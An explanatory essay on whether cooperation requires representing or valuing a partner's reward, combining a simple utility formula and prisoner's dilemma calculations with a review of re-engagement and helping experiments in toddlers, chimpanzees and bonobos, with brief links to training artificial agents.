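# Does cooperation require representing a partner's reward? Evidence from children, apes and trained agents

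## The claim, and three things it can mean

Cooperation is behaviour in which individuals act together, or one acts for another, to the benefit of at least one of them. Biologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much a cooperator needs to have in mind. One explanation is that each partner represents what the other stands to gain, and that this makes joint success rewarding in itself. For example, a woman who steadies a ladder while her neighbour fixes a gutter they share would be glad for her neighbour as well as for herself.

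The explanation comes from research on children and apes, but it also matters for machines, because engineers now train artificial agents to work with one another and with people. If cooperation depends on representing a partner's reward, then an agent that cooperates well must have acquired such a representation, and may be partway to caring about what its partner wants. But if cooperation can arise without one, good teamwork is not evidence that an agent has the representation or is any closer to caring.

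### Rewards, policies and kinds of cooperation

A reward function is a rule for scoring how good each outcome is for an agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, it is a piece of software that returns a number after each action, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total of those numbers. No one has such software for a person or a chimpanzee, so for them the term is shorthand for whatever ranking of outcomes best accounts for the individual's choices.

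A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It need not represent the reward function used to train it. Suppose a programmer writes a reward function that gives one point for every crate two warehouse robots deliver together. After enough training, the robots may have a policy that delivers crates very well but contains nothing that corresponds to "a delivered crate is worth a point". So an agent trained on a signal that includes its partner's success doesn't necessarily represent that success.

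Cooperation covers situations that make different demands on the parties. In some, both benefit, as when two people carry a sofa upstairs because neither could manage it alone. In others, one party gives up time or effort to help another, as when a passer-by picks up a stranger's spilled shopping. In a social dilemma, such as the one fishing crews face when they share a dwindling stock, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. A selfish agent has an obvious reason to help carry the sofa, a much weaker one to spare the fish, and apparently none to pick up the shopping. Self-interest can therefore easily explain why two animals in an experiment pull a rope together for food that both will eat.

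### Predicting, representing, valuing

The claim "She cooperates because she represents what her partner gains" is ambiguous, and it is easy to take evidence for one reading as evidence for another.

On the least demanding reading, a partner model is whatever an agent holds internally that lets it predict what its partner will do. If an office worker goes to the coffee machine at ten every morning, a colleague who has noticed can predict when she will be away from her desk. He could do this with only a table of her habits, without knowing why she goes.

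Representing her reward means having an estimate of how good different outcomes are for her. In this case, the estimate is that she wants coffee. If the coffee machine is moved to the third floor, the table of habits still predicts that she will go to the now-empty alcove, but an estimate of what she wants, combined with some knowledge of the building, predicts that she will go upstairs. Developmental psychologists make the same distinction for infants. A baby who knows only what people usually do can predict their actions in familiar settings. Understanding that people have goals lets a baby predict them in at least some new settings too.

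Computer scientists have built agents that make this second kind of inference. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes goal recognition, which infers goals from observed behaviour, and goal mirroring, in which an agent uses its own planner to generate and compare hypotheses about someone else's goals. Roughly, the agent works out which goals would have led its own planner to choose the actions it observes, and the method doesn't require it to want the other to achieve its goal.

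Valuing a partner's reward means letting it count in one's own. A simple formula captures this:

u = own reward + w × partner's reward

Here u is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, and w is the weight it gives its partner's reward. A selfish agent has w = 0. At w = 1 the agent gives its partner's reward as much weight as its own, and when w is below zero it prefers its partner to do badly. From here on, "valuing" a partner's reward means having w above zero.

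A con artist can represent what his victim wants without valuing it. A good one knows whether she wants company, a quick profit or the feeling of being cleverer than other people, and may know it better than her friends do. His w is zero, and his accurate picture of her wants makes him more dangerous because it helps him take her money.

It is less clear whether one can value a partner's reward without representing it. A person presumably can't, or not to much effect, since someone who wishes a friend well but has no idea what is good for her will struggle to help her. With artificial agents, the programmer can compute the partner's reward and add it to the training signal. Training then pushes the agent towards actions that benefit the partner, whether or not the agent ever estimates that benefit. For any claim about w, we should therefore ask whether the weight is in the training signal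 the programmer supplied or in something the agent itself computes.

The formula needs a common scale for both partners' rewards. If we double the numbers measuring the partner's reward, we must halve w to describe the same agent. A programmer can choose the scale for artificial agents, but there is no agreed way to set one for people. The formula need not lead to a regress when each partner's satisfaction includes pleasure in the other's success. If Ana and Ben each give weight w to the other's total satisfaction, u, then u(Ana) = r(Ana) + w × u(Ben) and u(Ben) = r(Ben) + w × u(Ana), where r is each one's own reward. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u(Ana) = (r(Ana) + w × r(Ben)) / (1 − w²). When 0 ≤ w < 1, the divisor is a positive constant, so Ana ranks outcomes exactly as she would under the simple formula.

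### Tomasello's account of joint goals

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has spent decades comparing young children with great apes, developed the best-known theory behind the claim. The theory starts with the individual agent. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes certain organisms as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them and monitor whether their actions are working. A thermostat is the simplest such system. It has a target temperature, a way to change the room's temperature and a way to sense when the two match. A goal, in this sense, is the agent's internal representation of the state it wants, not the state itself. An intention also includes a plan that the agent has chosen and committed to. Someone cutting up a wooden box may be opening it or making kindling, depending on their intention.

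To have a joint goal, two people must each want to achieve it together, and both must know that they both want this. Two children who each want a box open, and each know that the other does, don't have a joint goal if they are racing to open it first. Partners with a joint goal also keep both roles in mind, such as steadying the box and cutting it open, so that either could swap roles or help if the other has trouble. Tomasello calls the skills and motives that make all this possible shared intentionality. People often confirm a joint goal with a joint commitment ("Shall we?" "Sure"), after which each may reproach the other for wandering off or taking more than a fair share of the proceeds.

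He and his colleagues propose that infants acquire the basics over roughly their first fourteen months. *The SocialAI school*, which adapts the theory for builders of artificial agents, attributes human communication and social learning to two developmental steps. Children first collaborate with individual partners, and later take part in the conventions and norms of a whole group.

Tomasello accepts that great apes understand a good deal about what others are after. A subordinate chimpanzee, for instance, will go for the piece of food that a dominant rival cannot see. But he thinks apes lack the motive to share goals and experiences with others. So on his theory, understanding a partner's goals is not enough for the human kind of collaboration. Citing him for the view that representing a partner's gain produces cooperation leaves out this motive, which he considers the distinctive part of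 the theory.

Both halves have critics. Some primatologists hold that chimpanzees and orangutans do form joint goals and make joint commitments. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) accept that rich cognitive capacities may explain much human cooperation, but they argue, on comparative and theoretical grounds, that complex cognition is not necessary for forms of joint action or for cooperation to evolve. Tomasello could still be right about what happens when two four-year-olds build a tower, even if Downes and colleagues are right that plenty of cooperation in nature happens some other way.

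In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want human-like AI could benefit from studying how biological agents evolved. He describes the line leading to humans as a series of qualitatively distinct architectures of increasing complexity, after which humans came to form shared agencies that they coordinate through language. If the architectures do differ in kind, engineers can't assume that an agent that gets better at pursuing its own goals will eventually pursue joint ones, and they would have to design for joint goals separately.

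### What the language of reward leaves out

Tomasello writes about intentions and commitments. "The partner's reward" translates his view into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A goal translates easily into a reward function that equals 1 when the world matches the goal and 0 when it doesn't. The translation loses parts of his view, but it is very useful for studying mice, which can't describe their commitments, and neural networks trained on a reward function, for which reward is the only obvious starting point.

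Commitment is the most important. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) sets out the belief–desire–intention model, a long-standing way of designing artificial agents, in which an agent's intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. A reward function covers something like the desires, but not the commitment. Suppose two friends are halfway through painting a fence when one gets a better offer for the afternoon. If she is a reward-maximiser, she adds up the totals, including w times her friend's disappointment, and leaves if the sum favours leaving. If she has a joint commitment, she might still leave, but she would ask first, and would owe an apology if she didn't. Adding a fixed penalty for quitting wouldn't capture this, because the penalty would still apply after her friend released her by saying "go on, I'll finish". The penalty could be made to depend on the friend's consent, but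 then the reward function would be describing the commitment rather than explaining it.

The formula also captures the "together" in a joint goal poorly. Two old friends on different continents may care a great deal how the other is doing, which gives them a high w, yet have no joint goal. Two strangers pushing a stalled van have a joint goal but may hardly care what the other gets out of it. The two vocabularies come closer on a stronger reading of "joint goal", where the pair reach it only when both have benefited. Experiments with children who already have their own prize bear on which reading fits children. Even on the stronger reading, a list of payoffs leaves out wishes about a partner's motives. A person who invites a friend to the cinema, for example, wants her to come because she would like to, not because her mother made her.

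The formula also leaves out mutual knowledge. It describes one agent at a time, so Ana and Ben could each have a high w without either knowing that the other does. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) makes the related point that, in teams of people and software agents, representing a goal explicitly does not ensure that the participants interpret it compatibly or that the representation stays current as the work changes. The paper treats plans as a form of joint commitment and describes keeping goals aligned as continuing work.

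### A prisoner's dilemma, with and without caring

Leaving commitment aside, we can use the formula to calculate how much players must care about each other to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard test case, Ana and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

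| Ana's move | Ben's move | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Ana's u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5w |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + w |

If they play once and Ana is selfish, she does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Economists call such a choice dominant. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

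Now suppose Ana gives Ben's reward a weight of w. If Ben cooperates, she prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3w > 5, so w must be above 2/3. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when 5w > 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore her dominant choice when w is above 2/3.

When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, she prefers to cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator. At w = 1/2, cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 point so that Ben gains 4, which count as 2 to her, so she cooperates. Against a cooperator, she would have to give up 2 points to spare Ben a loss of 3, which counts as only 1.5, so she defects. Two such players can settle into a pattern where one exploits the other and neither wants to change. Caring half as much about one's partner as about oneself is a lot by ordinary standards, but it does not secure mutual cooperation in this game.

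Suppose instead that Ana is completely selfish but the game repeats. After each round, there is a fixed probability d of another. Ben plays tit for tat, so he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ana's previous move. Because his next move depends only on her last one, she has only three plans to compare.

- Always cooperating earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − d).
- Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 a round after that, for a total of 5 + d / (1 − d).
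- Alternating, so that she defects, makes amends and defects again, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5 / (1 − d²).

Steady cooperation earns at least as much as steady defection when d is at least 1/2, and at least as much as alternation when d is at least 2/3. So a selfish Ana does best by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is at least 2/3, an average of three or more rounds, though at exactly 2/3 alternation earns the same. At d = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30, steady defection 14 and alternation about 26.

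Both thresholds are 2/3 because both equal (5 − 3) / (3 − 0), which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator divided by what the exploited cooperator loses. In the single game Ben bears that loss, and it matters to Ana with weight w. In the repeated game Ana has a reason to cooperate even if she doesn't care about Ben's loss. If she exploits him and wants his cooperation back, she has to cooperate for a round while he defects, so she takes the same loss herself one round later, with weight d.

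In the repeated game, Ana doesn't need to represent Ben's reward. She needs to know how his moves depend on hers, which is a partner model, but she could learn this by trial and error without knowing that he prefers 3 to 0. Ben needs even less, since his rule only requires him to remember one move.

Valuing the partner is one of several routes to cooperation. Another is competition to be chosen as a partner, which may also have led people to value their partners. *A mutualistic approach to morality*, by Baumard, André and Sperber, describes an environment with this kind of competition. Others pass over anyone who offers less than the going rate and exploit anyone who offers more, so the best strategy is to share costs and benefits impartially. The paper separates the question of why fairness evolved from the question of how a fair person thinks. People who really cared about their partners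 may have left more descendants because others kept choosing them. If so, the disposition evolved through selfish advantage but is not itself selfish.

### What would count as evidence

*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that no existing framework for AI gives a causal account of when mentalizing (attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone) is necessary, sufficient or merely contributory. It also describes a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that put agents capable of mentalizing into realistic team tasks. Evaluators found that participants could complete the tasks without rich social interaction, so the agents had little need to mentalize. A team's success on such a task is therefore not evidence for or against mentalizing.

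A single agent that cooperates and demonstrably lacks the representation is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Tit for tat is such an agent in the repeated dilemma, because its complete strategy makes no reference to either player's payoffs. Narrower claims could still be true, for instance that toddlers need the representation to cooperate, or that one-off help for a stranger requires it. Researchers would support one of these claims if they removed the representation, left everything else intact, including the partner model, and found that cooperation collapsed. They can attempt something like this with a neural network or a mouse. Failed tests are weaker evidence, since a chimpanzee that stops cooperating may have misunderstood the apparatus or lost interest.

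Representing a partner's reward is not sufficient for cooperation, as the con artist shows. Valuing that reward is sufficient in the single dilemma, where Ana cooperates if w is above 2/3 and she knows the payoffs. But two people who each care only about the other's convenience can stand at a doorway indefinitely, both holding the door, because neither can predict who will go first. To show convincingly that valuing is sufficient, researchers would need to add it to an agent, change nothing else, and find that cooperation appears across many tasks, including some where the difficulty is in coordinating.

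Representing a partner's reward might also help cooperation without being necessary for it, which seems the most likely result for many tasks. Agents would then cooperate with or without the representation, but those with it would start sooner, cooperate more often, or cope better with an unfamiliar partner. The advantage would probably be largest where habits mislead, such as when someone has moved the coffee machine.

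In all of these tests, a selfish agent and a caring one will tend to act the same way as long as both partners' gains rise and fall together. An informative experiment therefore needs a choice in which one partner gains more only if the other gains less. If Ana and Ben both know that a round is the last, a selfish Ana defects even if Ben has cooperated throughout, because he has no later round in which to retaliate, while an Ana with w above 2/3 still cooperates. A researcher who can decode an estimate of the partner's reward from an animal's neurons or a network's internal activity has shown that the estimate exists, but not that it affects what the agent does. To show that, she would have to change the estimate so that the partner no longer seems to want the prize, keep the agent's predictions of the partner's movements the same, and see whether the agent stops helping.

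## When the partner stops playing: toddlers, chimpanzees and bonobos

An 18-month-old can't tell a researcher whether he has a joint goal, so she starts a game with him, stops partway through and watches what he does. He should try to bring her back if he thought of the game as something they were doing together, but he may carry on alone or wander off if he was only playing his own part. Psychologists call such an attempt re-engagement, and both Tomasello and his critics have relied on it.

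### Four activities and a 15-second pause

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), tested 32 children, half of them 18 months old and half 24 months, on four activities that each took two people. Two were problems with a toy as the prize. In the "elevator" task, one person pushed a cylinder up and held it there while the other reached in from the far side and took out the toy. In the second problem, two people pulled the handles at either end of a long tube to open it and get the toy out. The other two activities were social games with no prize. In one, a player sent a wooden block down either of two sloping tubes and the other caught it at the bottom in a tin can. In the other, both players bounced a block on a small cloth trampoline by holding its rim, and the trampoline collapsed if only one of them held on.

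Each child watched two experimenters demonstrate an activity and then did it with one of them, a man. On the third and fourth rounds, he stopped partway through and looked at the child for 15 seconds without responding to anything the child did. Then he resumed his part.

The researchers gave nearly the same activities to three young human-raised chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, two females aged 51 months and a male aged 33 months. Their partner was a caretaker who fed them and saw them every day. The researchers used food as the reward because toys had failed to motivate the chimpanzees. They also replaced the elevator with a door that the chimpanzees lifted.

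The researchers first sorted each pause by what the child or chimpanzee did for most of its 15 seconds. The children's figures below are averages across children, and the chimpanzees' are counts out of 22 pauses.

| Main behaviour during the pause | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, or played aimlessly with the apparatus | 23% | 17% | 8 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% | 11 |
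| Waited in position | 26% | 22% | 3 |
| Tried to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0 |

They also went through the children's pauses second by second, looking for any gesture, touch or word that directed the adult to the apparatus. By this broader measure, the children communicated in about 60% of pauses at 18 months and 64% at 24 months, and every child did so at least once. They pointed at the elevator's opening, pushed the dropped end of the tube towards the adult, or told him to lift it. The chimpanzees made no such attempts, although the researchers could not code their glances reliably and may have missed subtler signals.

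The chimpanzees cooperated when there was food to get. All three took the food when the caretaker lifted the door, and two of them learned to lift it for her. But none would play on the trampoline. Two threw a bell down the tubes after a lot of encouragement, but when it was their turn to catch, they used their hands and ignored the can.

A child with a joint goal in Tomasello's sense should try to win back a partner who drops out, while one who had only learned a routine or was copying the demonstration would have no reason to. Warneken and colleagues add that the children's signals concerned the adult's part in the task. A child who pushes the other handle towards the adult seems to know what the adult is supposed to do with it, and is not just upset that the fun has stopped. After getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put it back, which the researchers took as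 a sign that cooperating was rewarding in itself.

Some of the results fit this reading less well. The 18-month-olds tried to manage alone in more pauses than they tried to bring the man back, though the researchers describe solo attempts as infrequent. The elevator task produced more pauses per child than any other activity, so it counts most in the averages, and it offers a prize that gives even a selfish child a reason to want the adult back. In the tin-can game, 21 children failed to take up the catcher's role at the first attempt, and 11 of them wanted to throw the block instead. They seem to have cared a lot about which role they played.

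In the two-tube game, 24-month-olds usually sent the block down the tube where the man was waiting. The 18-month-olds chose no better than chance, and five of the 14 who played this role kept using one tube after he had moved to the other. Yet the younger children communicated with him in about as many pauses as the older ones did. Children apparently start asking a partner to come back before they can reliably adjust to where he is.

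### A partner or a tool?

The children may have prompted the adult to resume only because they wanted the toy and had noticed that getting it out required an adult's help. Warneken and colleagues call this treating the partner as a "social tool" and concede that they cannot fully rule it out. They reply that even a child who does this understands that the two roles depend on each other, and that children often wanted to continue after getting the toy. They also point out that the chimpanzees never tried to re-engage anyone.

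The chimpanzees' failure to re-engage the caretaker is poor evidence that they didn't care about her success. In other studies, the same three animals had handed objects to people, or taken a person's hand, when they couldn't open a container themselves. Even a selfish chimpanzee should have done the same here if it wanted the food in the tube and understood that opening it required a partner. The failure suggests that the chimpanzees had not grasped what the caretaker contributed, or that it did not occur to them to ask her.

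Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, tried to separate the two readings in children. Children of 21 and 27 months played games with an adult in two experiments. In some games they physically needed him to get a concrete result, and in others they could get it by themselves. A child who sees the adult as a tool should want him back only when she needs him. But according to the summary in MacLean and Hare's *Spontaneous Triadic Engagement in Bonobos (Pan paniscus) and Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2013), the children were just as likely to re-engage him when they could finish alone as when they needed him. They were also more likely to try when he seemed unable to continue than when he seemed unwilling.

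The first result is strong evidence against the vending-machine child, but not against a child who finds games more fun in company. The second shows that toddlers respond to the reason a partner has stopped. They may do this by working out what he wants, but they could also have learned, without estimating anyone's wants, that people who are fumbling accept help and people who refuse tend to keep refusing.

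### Games that suit apes

MacLean and Hare also doubted that the 2006 experiment had given chimpanzees a fair test. Only three chimpanzees took part, and the games were complicated ones designed for children. The children had handled the equipment before the demonstrations but the chimpanzees had not, so its novelty may have distracted them. If they never became engaged in a game, the caretaker had little to interrupt.

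The two researchers ran five experiments with a total of 119 chimpanzees and bonobos at two African sanctuaries. In the first, an experimenter played with one of two identical objects in front of young apes, who could approach either. Of the time they spent near the objects, chimpanzees spent 70% by the one the human was playing with and bonobos 66%, so young apes do like playing with a person and a toy.

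The apes were less keen on playing with one another than with a human. Given three ropes and a familiar companion, they spent 5% of the time touching the same rope as the companion. When a human played with the middle rope, they spent 46% of the time touching it with him. The comparison is confounded, because every pair was tested with the human second and a moving rope is more interesting than a still one. With only one rope, companions touched it at the same time for about half the trial, so they could evidently tolerate sharing. MacLean and Hare concluded that the apes had lacked the motivation to share in the three-rope version.

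The fourth experiment added interruptions. The experimenter threw a ball to each ape and encouraged it to throw the ball back, or poked and tickled it with a stick, then put the object down and sat passively for 30 seconds. Of 22 apes, 59% deliberately returned the ball at least once. When the ball game stopped, chimpanzees touched the experimenter in 32% of pauses and bonobos in 28%. When the stick game stopped, chimpanzees did so in 64% of pauses and bonobos in 69%. On their own, these figures could be taken as evidence that apes also try to re-engage a partner.

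MacLean and Hare then repeated the ball game with a control condition. In the control, the ball lay within the ape's reach, but the experimenter left it alone and played by patting and grasping the ape's hands and feet before going still. If the apes touched him to restart the ball game, they should have done so more often after the ball game than after the patting. Chimpanzees touched him in an average of 2.3 out of four pauses after playing ball and 3.1 after the patting, and bonobos in 0.6 and 1.1, differences small enough to be due to chance. The apes seem to have wanted his attention in general. MacLean and Hare concluded that apes enjoy simple games with people, but that humans may still have a stronger motive for doing things together.

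The 2006 study with children had no such control. Many of the children's signals were specific to the task, so they were less likely to be general bids for attention. But a child might look at a man and point at a toy even if the two had not just been playing with it.

In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) chose a game better suited to apes, a tug-of-war with a garden hose. They tested 13 adult and five infant bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and five adult chimpanzees at a French zoo. An adult ape is much stronger than a person, so it had to hold back or it would pull the hose into its cage. After the two had pulled back and forth, the human let go and stood still, either facing the ape or with their back turned.

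The researchers counted re-engagement in a pause if the ape gestured, vocalized or made a facial expression towards the human, or did something that was part of the game, such as handing back the hose or jerking it through the mesh.

| Group | Re-engaged in first pause | Re-engaged at least once | Share of all pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult bonobos | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 29 of 52 (56%) |
| Adult chimpanzees | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 43 of 58 (74%) |
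| Infant bonobos | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 29 (34%) |

A single act was enough to count as re-engagement for the apes, so their results are more fairly compared with the toddlers' 60% to 64% than with the 22% and 38% in which re-engagement took up most of the pause. On that comparison, the adult apes look much like the children, though the games, the pauses and the acts that counted all differed.

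The adults' behaviour was also closely tied to the game. Adult bonobos used the hose or mimed the pulling in 28 of the 29 pauses in which they tried to re-engage the human, and adult chimpanzees did so in 30 of 43. The infant bonobos mostly touched the human, who was usually their surrogate mother, and Heesen and colleagues suggest that they may have feared she was leaving. These infants were between two and a half and four and a half years old, as were the three chimpanzees in the 2006 study. Age may therefore explain part of the earlier failure, although nobody has tried the hose game with infant chimpanzees.

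Heesen and colleagues note that they had no condition in which a human stood passively without having played first, so some signals may have been general bids for attention, as in MacLean and Hare's last experiment. They also say that apes may enjoy tug-of-war and understand that it needs a cooperating human, without any sense of joint commitment. They regard re-engagement as necessary but not sufficient for commitment, and apply the same caution to young children.

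A better comparison is between playing together and playing side by side. Heesen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, led by Maria Gräfenhain, in which an adult stopped playing either a game she shared with the child or one they had each been playing separately. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring her back after the shared game. Two-year-olds, who are closer in age to the children in the 2006 study, apparently did not distinguish between the two.

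### The quarrel over bonobo grooming

Bonobos also resumed grooming each other after Heesen's team interrupted them, in an experiment with 15 bonobos described in Science News' *Bonobos, much like humans, show commitment to completing a joint task*. Bonobos groom each other anyway, so the result doesn't depend on their learning a human game. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021) argue that commitment also shows in how partners begin and end an activity. They looked for entry and exit phases in 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos.

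Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, use such findings in a broader case against Tomasello's theory. The theory dates shared intentionality to about 400,000 years ago, when human ancestors came to depend on one another for food. Much of the evidence that apes lack it comes from tests that they fail and young children pass. Sauciuc and Persson argue that the results from both groups are unreliable. Experimenters often pair apes who would not have chosen each other and give them artificial tasks, while the children come mostly from rich Western societies.

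The review cites a study of infants in six settings, three human and three chimpanzee. The ways infants and their companions attended to things together varied within each species, and the two ranges overlapped. The review also cites evidence that chimpanzees and bonobos are more likely to give an alarm call when their companions don't know about a threat, which benefits the listener more obviously than the caller. It finds young children less generous in sharing food than the theory implies. It claims that ape and human cooperation differ in degree, not that apes cooperate as well as people do. The review is selective by its own description, and it is stronger as a case against a sharp divide between species than as an account of what goes on in apes or humans.

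Sauciuc and Persson report re-engagement attempts by all the great ape species. They also report that the ape who broke off an activity is usually the one to restart it, and that apes signal more to partners they know less well or who differ from them in rank. People take similar care with acquaintances. An ape that returns after breaking off may feel that it owes its partner something. Or it may be going back to an activity it was enjoying, which it has to do itself because it was the one that left.

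According to Sauciuc and Persson, Tomasello takes the second view and says that such apes merely prefer a rewarding activity, or prefer company to being alone. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022), he himself argues that apes collaborate flexibly but seemingly don't form joint goals that create obligations between partners, at least not as young children do. He considers it better evidence of commitment when individuals carry on until the partner has also reached their goal, protest when the partner quits, or apologize when they quit themselves.

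The two reviewers object that these criteria rely on language, and that even Western children only begin to meet them at preschool age. They have a point about consistency, because if liking the activity is enough to explain why a bonobo returns to grooming, it is also enough to explain why a toddler holds out a handle to a man who has stopped pulling. Tomasello can still say that his new criteria are better than the old one, but the 2006 result is then much weaker evidence of joint goals in children under two.

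### Whose enjoyment?

Re-engagement is weak evidence that a child represents her partner's reward, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that getting a toy out is worth 4 to a girl, and that doing it with an adult is worth another 3 because she likes company. When the adult stops, she can ask him to come back, which takes effort equivalent to losing 1 and works half the time. If she can't get the toy without him, asking brings an expected 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. If she could get it alone, he adds only the company, so asking brings 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Both are more than the 1 she loses in effort, so she asks in both cases, even if she gives his reward no weight (w = 0).

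A girl who wants the toy and is indifferent to company would ask when she needed the adult, for an expected 2, but not when she could manage alone. The 2012 experiment can distinguish her from the sociable but selfish girl, but it can't show whether a sociable girl also values the adult's reward. If playing is worth 2 to him and she has w = 1/2, asking brings her another 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 in each case, but she would ask even without this extra value.

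Caring could even make her ask less. If the man has stopped because he is bored, resuming the game is bad for him, so a girl with w above zero should be more willing than a selfish one to let him rest. The toddlers persisted more with a partner who was unable to continue than with one who was unwilling, as we would expect if they cared about him, since he presumably still wanted to play. But a selfish child would behave the same way if she expected an unwilling partner to refuse, so this behavior requires a model of the partner but not caring about him.

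The chance that asking will work may also explain why it matters so much who the partner is, since adults generally respond when a small child wants something and other toddlers often don't. Warneken and colleagues mention earlier research in which toddlers playing in pairs almost never used a gesture or command to restart a stalled activity before they were 30 months old. The youngest children who signalled to the man in Warneken and colleagues' own study were a year younger than that.

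The apes' apparently considerate restraint in the tug-of-war is open to the same doubt. An ape that cared only about its own fun would also go easy on a weaker partner, because pulling at full strength would end the game. It would need to predict how its pulling would affect the human's grip, but it wouldn't need to know whether the human was having a good time.

When researchers say that cooperation is rewarding in itself, they may therefore mean only that a child likes doing things with people. That enjoyment is her own reward, and two such children could play together without either representing what the other gets out of it. Of Tomasello's newer criteria, continuing until the partner has also succeeded comes closest to distinguishing a child who works for her own reward from one who represents her partner's, and it doesn't require language. Once a child has her own prize, she no longer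 needs to keep working to get it, though she may still continue because she likes the company.

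## The child who has already been paid: working on for the partner's reward

Suppose two children are working an apparatus that takes two people and holds a prize for each, and one child gets her prize early. She has nothing more to gain, but her partner will get his prize only if both keep working. If she wanted only her own prize, she should stop then.

Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, tested whether children who had already received their reward would keep working for their partner's. The 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked in pairs of peers, so no adult could keep the game going. The older children eagerly helped the partner who had not yet been rewarded, but the younger ones did not. The older children helped less readily in a control condition where the two had not been collaborating.

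Hamann and colleagues ran a second study to check whether the younger children had stopped because they didn't realize that their partner still needed them. They found that 2.5-year-olds did understand how the task worked.

### Cooperation comes first

At 18 months, children already do two-person tasks with an adult and try to get him to rejoin when he stops. The 2.5-year-olds in this experiment worked with another child until the first prize came out. So children cooperate for a year or more before they reliably keep working for a partner's reward after getting their own. A toddler may be glad if her partner wins something too, but that doesn't seem to be why she does her part.

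The younger children may have given their partner's reward some weight and still stopped. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to the partner, and the effort of going on lowers u by 1 for the child who already has her prize. Under the formula for u, she goes on only if 4w is more than 1, so w, the weight she gives his reward, must be above 1/4. A child with w = 0.2 would stop, though she would be pleased to see him get his prize if it took no effort. Effort may also explain part of the change with age. If the work lowers u by only 0.5 for a stronger and more skilful 3.5-year-old, she goes on at any w above 1/8, including 0.2.

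The control condition is harder to fit to the formula. The prize is worth as much to the unlucky child whether or not the two have been collaborating. If helping also costs the same, a child with a fixed w should help equally readily in both cases, and the older children didn't. Either working with someone raises w for that person, at least for a while, or a second motive is at work. We could write the second possibility as

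u = own reward + w × partner's reward + c

where c is what it is worth to the child to see a joint activity through, whatever anyone gets out of it. When there is no joint activity, c is zero. A child with w = 0 and c = 2 would go on in the experiment and refuse in the control. So would a child with w = 0.2 and c = 0.5, since 0.8 + 0.5 is more than the 1 she loses in effort and 0.8 alone is less. The older children helped less readily in the control, which is not the same as never, so c alone probably doesn't account for all of their helping.

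Tomasello and his collaborators have explained the result in different ways. Hamann and colleagues concluded that children were beginning to appreciate the normative side of collaboration, meaning what partners owe each other, which corresponds to c. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, list the result as a case of helping partners and discuss joint commitments under a separate heading. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, uses the result to argue that children are more strongly motivated to collaborate than apes. A child could have any one of these motives without the other two.

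Li and colleagues also note that children as young as two help others and share with them. So the 2.5-year-olds probably didn't lack goodwill in general. Having worked with someone made the older children more willing to help, and the younger ones may have lacked whatever produced this effect.

### What the chimpanzees did

Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave chimpanzees a similar task in which they pulled to get food. In one condition, a chimpanzee had received its food without working for it, and its companion needed help to get food too. In another, the two had already begun collaborating when one needed the other's help. In the control, a chimpanzee could help, but its companion didn't need it.

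The chimpanzees often helped, and did so significantly more in both conditions where the companion needed help than in the control. The companions didn't beg or signal, although the helpers had reason to know from past experience that their companions wanted the food. But unlike the children, the chimpanzees helped no more during collaboration than without it.

Tomasello, a co-author of the paper, describes the result differently in his 2023 summary. He cites the experiment as evidence that chimpanzees stop collaborating as soon as they have their reward, whereas children persist until the partner has hers. He may mean that having collaborated gave the chimpanzees no extra reason to continue, which the paper supports. But someone who read only the summary would think that chimpanzees leave their partner without food once they have their own, whereas the paper reports that they often helped.

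An animal with a fixed w above zero would behave much as these chimpanzees did, helping when its companion stood to gain, whether or not the two had been working together. The simple formula fits the chimpanzees better than the 3.5-year-olds. Modelling the children requires either a w that changes with the partner's recent history or the extra term c.

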